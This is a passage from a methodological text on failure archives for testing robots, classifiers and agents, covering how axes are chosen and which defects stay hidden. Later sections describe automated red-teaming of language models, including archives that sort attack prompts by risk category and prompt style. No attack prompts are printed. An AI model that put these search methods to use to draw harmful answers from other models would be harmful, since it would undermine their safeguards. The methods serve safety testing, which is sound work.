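The tester can instead make the seed part of the scenario, as Betten and colleagues did with the key that fixes all chance events in their game tests. Every failure can then be replayed, and the search can try new seeds as well as new settings. But neighboring seeds produce unrelated events, so mutating a seed amounts to drawing a new one at random. The search will also collect unlucky seeds, so the tester still has to run each elite under fresh seeds to see how often the agent fails.

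It is better to turn important chance events into settings of the scenario. If the tester sets when a person steps out of the doorway, the search can shift that moment by a tenth of a second at a time and move toward a collision. The moment can also serve as an axis of the archive, which a seed can't usefully do.

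## Which failures stay hidden because the tester chose the axes?

One objection to failure archives is that they confirm what the tester expects. Testers pick axes they already consider important. For example, a tester who uses the moment when someone steps out of a doorway as an axis must already suspect that people in doorways cause trouble. The search then spreads its tests along the chosen axes, and the full map looks complete. But a full map of corridor widths and impact speeds shows only that the search reached every combination of the two. It would look just as full if the delivery robot also had a defect that depends on the lighting.

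Suppose the robot fails when the floor is reflective and a person approaches from the left, and one in 20,000 random scenarios has this combination. If nothing steers the search toward it, 5,000 tests have only a 22 percent chance of including such a scenario, even if they fill every cell of the archive.

The objection is too strong in two respects. The results can contradict the tester's expectations about the chosen axes, for example if failure scores are equally high at every corridor width. Severe failures can also enter an archive without an axis of their own. No axis in the robot arm study measured whether the bottles stood in a line, and no axis in the football study measured the eleven mistakes that viewers later named. These failures entered the archives because they scored high. The failures most likely to stay hidden are therefore unexpected and also mild or rare.

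### Four reasons a failure is missing

| Reason | Example with the delivery robot | What could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario generator can't produce it | The simulator has no wet floors, so the robot never skids | A better simulator or tests in a real building |
| The test oracle doesn't flag it | The robot blocks a fire exit for a minute but delivers on time | A stricter oracle, applied to the stored episodes |
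| No axis responds to it | The robot misjudges doors in dim light, but the axes are corridor width and impact speed | An axis for brightness |
| A worse failure takes its cell | A crash replaces an endless loop in a corridor of similar width | The log of discarded episodes, or an axis that separates loops from crashes |

Only the last two are due to the descriptor. No choice of axes will make the robot skid in a simulator without wet floors.

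If no axis responds to the lighting, the search gains nothing from trying dim corridors and may never do so. If it tries one by chance, the failure competes with ordinary crashes for a cell and may be discarded. The log shows which of these happened. A failure can also be missing because the search ended too early.

A tester who knows of one real failure can use it to check the whole procedure. They first try to build the scenario by hand, which shows whether the generator can produce it. They then run it, check whether the oracle flags it as a failure, and try to add the episode to the finished archive. If an existing elite keeps it out, the failure was hidden by competition for a cell. If it enters the archive, the search never reached it, and a new axis or a larger budget may help.

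### Choosing features for DeepHyperion

In 2021, Zohdinasab and colleagues documented how they chose the axes for DeepHyperion, which tested a classifier of handwritten digits and a self-driving car in simulation. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Propose: in a pilot study, assessors look at a small sample of inputs and at what the system did with them. They name the features they notice and rate each one, usually on a five-level scale.
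2. Agree: two assessors rate each input in the pilot. They discuss ratings that differ by more than one level, and they can add features that they overlooked.
3. Label: the assessors divide a larger sample among themselves and rate it.
4. Measure: the team designs several formulas for each feature and keeps the one that correlates best with the ratings, if the correlation is statistically significant.

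The assessors were the researchers themselves, three for the digits and four for the roads. The pilots used 30 digits and 40 roads, and the larger samples had 600 digits and 400 roads. In the table, agreement is the share of pilot inputs on which two assessors differed by at most one level:

| Input | Feature | Formula | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
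| | Discontinuity | Total distance between consecutive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| | Rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | – | 0.43 |
| | Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Road | Smoothness | Smallest radius of any bend | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| | Complexity | Number of turns | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| | Orientation | Number of different directions the road takes | 89.5% | 0.66 |

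For the car, Zohdinasab and colleagues added two measures of driving quality from earlier research: the variation in steering angle and the average distance from the center of the lane.

DeepHyperion dropped the smoothness of digits as an axis because the assessors often disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings. Sharp corners could still cause the classifier to misread digits, but none of the remaining axes would show this.

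Small pilots can also miss features. Nobody tagged rotation in the pilot, and it came up only in the discussion afterward. If a feature appears in 1 percent of images, a sample of 30 has a 74 percent chance of missing it.

Statistical significance is weak evidence that a formula closely matches people's ratings, because with 630 rated images even a correlation of about 0.08 would be significant. The rotation formula's correlation was well above that, at 0.43, but the formula still accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in the ratings, so digits that look equally tilted to a person can end up far apart on that axis.

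The procedure therefore selects features that people notice and a program can measure. It doesn't test whether a feature separates different defects. Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure depends on experts being able to define meaningful features, which can be hard for systems with complex inputs.

### What changed with the pair of features

For the digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion 30 times with each of the three possible pairs of features, for an hour each time and always starting from images of the digit 5:

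| Axes | Average number of failures per run |
|---|---|
| Rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| Discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |

The classifier, the time limit and the search settings were the same, so the sixfold difference in failures came from the choice of axes. The results don't include the total number of tests, so they don't show what share failed. The difference probably arose because thin digits that lean left were especially prone to misclassification. An archive with axes for rotation and boldness has cells for such digits, and the search keeps mutating whatever is in those cells.

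For the car, Zohdinasab and colleagues tried five of the ten possible pairs of axes. None of the five included the road's orientation, although its formula had the highest correlation of the three road features. With lane position and steering variation as axes, an average of 53 of the 112 filled cells contained a failure.

They also looked for cells in which failure was very likely, meaning that more than 80 percent of the tests in the cell failed and the lower confidence limit was above 65 percent. Two of the three maps they show had a clear region of such cells, and both used the car's lane position as an axis. The map of turns and tightest bends had none, even though that search found about 143 failures per run. The archive therefore showed that the experts' road features predicted failure less well than one might expect.

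Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of the car's behavior may describe the conditions for failure better than features of the road. But one behavior axis is the car's average distance from the center of its lane, and the failure score was also based on distance from the center. A car that stays near the edge on average is already close to leaving the lane, so this axis partly measures the failure itself.

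*TopoMap* replaces the assessors with a learned map. It compresses each input in an existing collection to a few numbers and groups similar inputs into regions. It builds many such maps in different ways, trains a classifier to tell the regions of each map apart, and picks the map on which the classifier does best. Regions that a classifier can tell apart probably differ in some recognizable feature. In a human study, participants' judgments agreed with the map, especially when the images were easy to interpret.

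The resulting maps differed substantially from DeepHyperion's, so the learned features were different from the ones people had identified. A learned map still depends on the initial collection. If that collection has no blurred digits, for example, the map has no region for them.

### Preset categories in tests of language models

Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that lead it to give harmful answers. Samvelyan describes an early archive for red-teaming, Rainbow Teaming, which Meta used to test and improve its Llama 3 models. Its axes were lists of categories that the testers wrote in advance.

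*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also uses lists for its axes. One axis divides the harm an answer could do into 14 risk categories, and the other divides the ways a prompt can present its request into 11 styles, giving 154 cells. A safety classifier assigns the risk category from the prompt and the answer, and a language model assigns the style from the prompt alone, so the archive has one outcome axis and one scenario axis.

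Such an archive can fill only the categories on its lists. The model that classifies style must pick one of 11 styles, with no "other" option, so it files a new style under whichever label seems closest. The new style then has to compete with ordinary examples of that label. Most of the styles came from Rainbow Teaming, but Wang and colleagues added one for plain, undisguised requests. Without it, a model's failure to refuse a plain request would have had no suitable cell.

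A harm outside the 14 risk categories can stay hidden because the archive has no cell for it and the classifier may not detect it. The same classifier assigns the category and supplies the failure score, so it may score an answer as safe when it fails to detect the harm. Adding a category to the axis would help only if the classifier could detect that kind of harm.

Earlier methods rewarded prompts for using different words or having different embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Wang and colleagues argue that prompts can differ in these ways without differing in risk or style. They trained several prompt-writing models to produce requested combinations of category and style. These models filled 96 to 98 percent of the cells for three target models, while a method that rewarded different embeddings filled 74 to 80 percent.

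This comparison favors the new method because it trained on the same categories that are used to measure its coverage. A filled cell also doesn't have to contain a severe failure. For one target model, the QD-score was 102 with about 148 filled cells, an average of 0.69 per cell out of a possible 1.

Wang and colleagues then had a different language model reassign the styles. The QD-scores fell by 2 to 10 percent, but their method still ranked first for all three target models, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. This check doesn't test the list itself, because the new judge used the same 11 styles. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of other lists to future work.

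### Groups from text similarity instead of a grid

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using lists. They compared two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model that estimates whether two texts imply each other.

They also compared two grouping rules. A leader rule admits a prompt if it is close enough to the group's highest-scoring prompt. A chain rule links prompts that are close to each other, so two very different prompts can share a group if a series of intermediate prompts connects them.

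Shelar and Desell applied each combination to the same 3,139 prompts, with the same similarity threshold:

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Groups | Prompts without a group | Group members that were off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 356 | 30% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings | Chain | 167 | 25% | 1.7% |
| Mutual implication | Leader | 463 | 50% | 6.6% |
| Mutual implication | Chain | 10 | 39% | 80.6% |

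The number of groups ranges from 10 to 463 for the same prompts. The chain rule in the last row also required more neighbors around a prompt than in the second row. With the same requirement, there were 86 groups, but one still held 88 percent of the grouped prompts.

Shelar and Desell then ran ten searches with each of the four combinations, with 2,000 prompts per run. They measured the diversity of the 50 highest-scoring prompts with an encoder they had not used to form the groups. This diversity fell during the search in every configuration, and no method reliably slowed the decline.

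The number of groups was also a poor predictor of how well the best prompts scored. The search with mutual implication and the chain rule ended with a median of two groups. Its best prompts had a median score of 0.80, the same as in a search with 55 groups and higher than in one with 89, although ten runs were too few to rank the searches reliably.

Wang and colleagues report more diversity than earlier methods, while Shelar and Desell report a decline during the search. These results are compatible because the archive with preset categories gained coverage on its own axes, whereas the outside encoder measured how similar the texts were. Neither study shows how many different weaknesses in the target models caused the failures. Shelar and Desell state that different prompt texts don't have to produce different behavior in the model.

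### Which planted defects do the axes reveal?

A tester could compare axes directly by planting known defects in a policy, running the same failure search with several sets of axes, and counting how many defects each archive keeps. No published study appears to have done this, though two experiments with planted defects come close.

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) tested a language-model agent that answers airline customers and can call tools, for example to cancel a reservation. A second model read the agent's instructions and wrote 90 test conversations. They covered 30 requirements in three kinds of situation: ordinary requests, edge cases, and harmless requests that look adversarial. The conversations also varied across eight invented customer types.

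Yadav then made seven versions of the agent, each with one defect. A defect counted as detected if the overall pass rate dropped by more than 10 percentage points and the 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. The 90 tests detected one of the seven defects.

Many of the others had little chance of being detected. A defect can directly turn a pass into a failure only in tests that it affects and that the agent passed before. If b of the N tests meet both conditions, the largest drop that the defect can cause is:

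ceiling = b / N

One defect removed the tool for canceling reservations. It affected 12 tests, of which the agent had passed eight, so it could lower the overall pass rate by at most 8/90, or about 9 percentage points. All eight tests failed without the tool, but these failures could not reach the 10-point threshold on their own. Among the 12 affected tests, the pass rate fell by 67 points. A tester who looks at each cell can therefore find a defect that an average over the archive hides.

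The archive's axes didn't cover two other defects. In one version, Yadav deleted the rule about cancellations within 24 hours. None of the 30 requirements covered that rule, so the archive had no cell for it. Another version always transferred the customer to a human. This raised the share of conversations with a transfer from 36 to 84 percent on a separate set of 50 handwritten tests, but none of the axes recorded transfers. The 90 tests still detected this defect, and only this one, because it affected so many conversations that the overall pass rate fell by 14 points.

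Yadav also varied one axis, the kind of situation tested. Sets of 30 ordinary requests detected none of the seven defects. Sets of 30 tests drawn from all three kinds of situation, with 20 random sets for each defect, made six detections in 140 attempts. Five of the six were of the defect that makes the agent transfer every customer. This is weak evidence that adding kinds of situation helps detect defects, partly because the mixed sets also covered different requirements.

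The experiment is a pilot. Most tests ran once, and the same language model played the agent, the customer and the judge. The tests were fixed in advance, so the experiment shows whether an archive's axes expose a new defect, but not whether they would help a search find it.

*TopoMap* evaluated its learned regions by using a tool to plant faults in neural networks and measuring which regions contained inputs that exposed them. Some combinations of regions exposed every fault with 9 percent of the inputs, while random samples of that size had a 65 percent chance of exposing one. But the evaluation combined regions according to the faults they exposed, which a tester looking for unknown faults doesn't know.

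On handwritten digits, fault-exposing inputs were also denser in the learned regions than in DeepHyperion's map, by 8 percentage points for one group of faults and 12 for another. This is the closest comparison between hand-chosen and learned axes on known defects, and it favors the learned axes. However, it tested a classifier rather than a policy that acts over many steps, and it measured the density of fault-exposing inputs, not how many faults each map separates.

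### In defense of preset axes

Preset axes, unlike learned ones, come with a list that people can check for omissions. Anyone can read Yadav's 30 requirements and notice that the 24-hour rule is missing before running a test, and critics can point to a harm that isn't among the 14 risk categories.

Named categories also let testers compare systems. Wang and colleagues used the same 154 cells for three target models, so a tester can look up the same combination of risk and style for each. If the axes came from each model's own failures, the cells could mean something different for each model. A second judge can also relabel the entries, which requires knowing what the axes stand for.

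Replacing preset axes doesn't remove the tester's assumptions. Learned descriptors depend on their training data and tend to preserve whatever varies most. In Shelar and Desell's experiment, the similarity measure and the grouping rule had as much influence as a list of categories would have, but their effects were harder to predict.

These are good reasons to report results on preset axes. They don't justify searching with those axes alone, because someone has to think of a category before noticing that it is missing.

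### Checking with a second descriptor

A tester can measure the diversity of the results with a descriptor that the search never used. Bartlett and colleagues, for example, clustered failing scenarios and failed trajectories separately. A second measure can give the opposite result from the first. The lander's failures filled many more cells, but their final states were closer together. Betten and colleagues counted the situations that other agents encountered in their tests, and the counts suggested that the archive's axes didn't suit the game Breakout.

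Using a second descriptor has the most evidence behind it of the remedies, but that evidence is about detecting a problem, not solving it. If the two descriptors disagree, the tester knows that the number of filled cells is unreliable but not which descriptor is closer to the causes of the failures. A second descriptor also can't show failures that the search never produced. It works best if it uses different information from the original axes, such as the end of the trajectory when the axes describe its start.

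### Several archives and a sample of the discards

A tester can also keep several archives with different axes. For the delivery robot, an archive organized by corridor width and another organized by impact speed each miss one of the three defects, but together they represent all of them.

Searching with several archives can also produce failures that a search with one would miss. The best evidence comes from maze experiments by Pugh, Soros and Stanley, although they looked for good policies and did not count defects.

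A map can leave out most of the failures a search finds. DeepHyperion's search with rotation and boldness found an average of 7,292 failures per run, but its final map could hold at most 625, one in each cell of a 25 × 25 grid. At least 91 percent of the failures were therefore left out. Many were probably near-copies, but confirming that would require inspecting them.

Suppose the delivery robot's archive discards 1,800 failures, and a mild defect caused 36 of them. A random sample of 100 discarded failures has an 87 percent chance of including at least one of the 36. If the defect caused only two, the chance is 11 percent. Grouping the discarded failures by a second descriptor and sampling from every group can improve the odds. No experiments seem to have measured how many additional defects testers find this way.

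Storing more entries per cell helps less if the archive ranks them by score. Wang and colleagues' archive could hold 5,000 prompts during training, an average of about 32 per cell. Once a cell was full, a new prompt had to outscore the lowest-scoring one there to enter, so near-copies of a severe failure could still displace a different, milder one.

### Human review and revised axes

People can recognize failures that the axes don't measure, as the viewers of the football games did. But if they see only the elites, they will miss every defect that the archive has discarded, so their sample should include discarded failures too. They may also disagree about what they see. DeepHyperion's assessors agreed on the boldness of every pilot digit but on the smoothness of only 66 percent, even when a difference of one level counted as agreement.

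Their observations can supply axes for another search, as Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommended after their robot arm study. In a small example, the later package study by Bhatt and colleagues took its axis for wrong guesses from a failure in the earlier work, and this axis helped expose a delay with a different cause. The robot and the task were also different, so the new axis may not be the only reason the delay was found.

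Yadav proposes a similar revision for language-model agents. The axes would record which tools the agent calls and whether it refuses a request or transfers the customer. A program can read these actions from the transcript, and the defect that makes an agent transfer every customer would then have a cell in the archive. Yadav has not tested the proposal.

Axes based on the first round's failures can still miss a defect that produced no failures in that round. A tester can therefore reserve part of the budget for random scenarios and inspect all the failures among them, including the mild ones. Random testing is inefficient at finding rare failures, but it doesn't depend on the axes.
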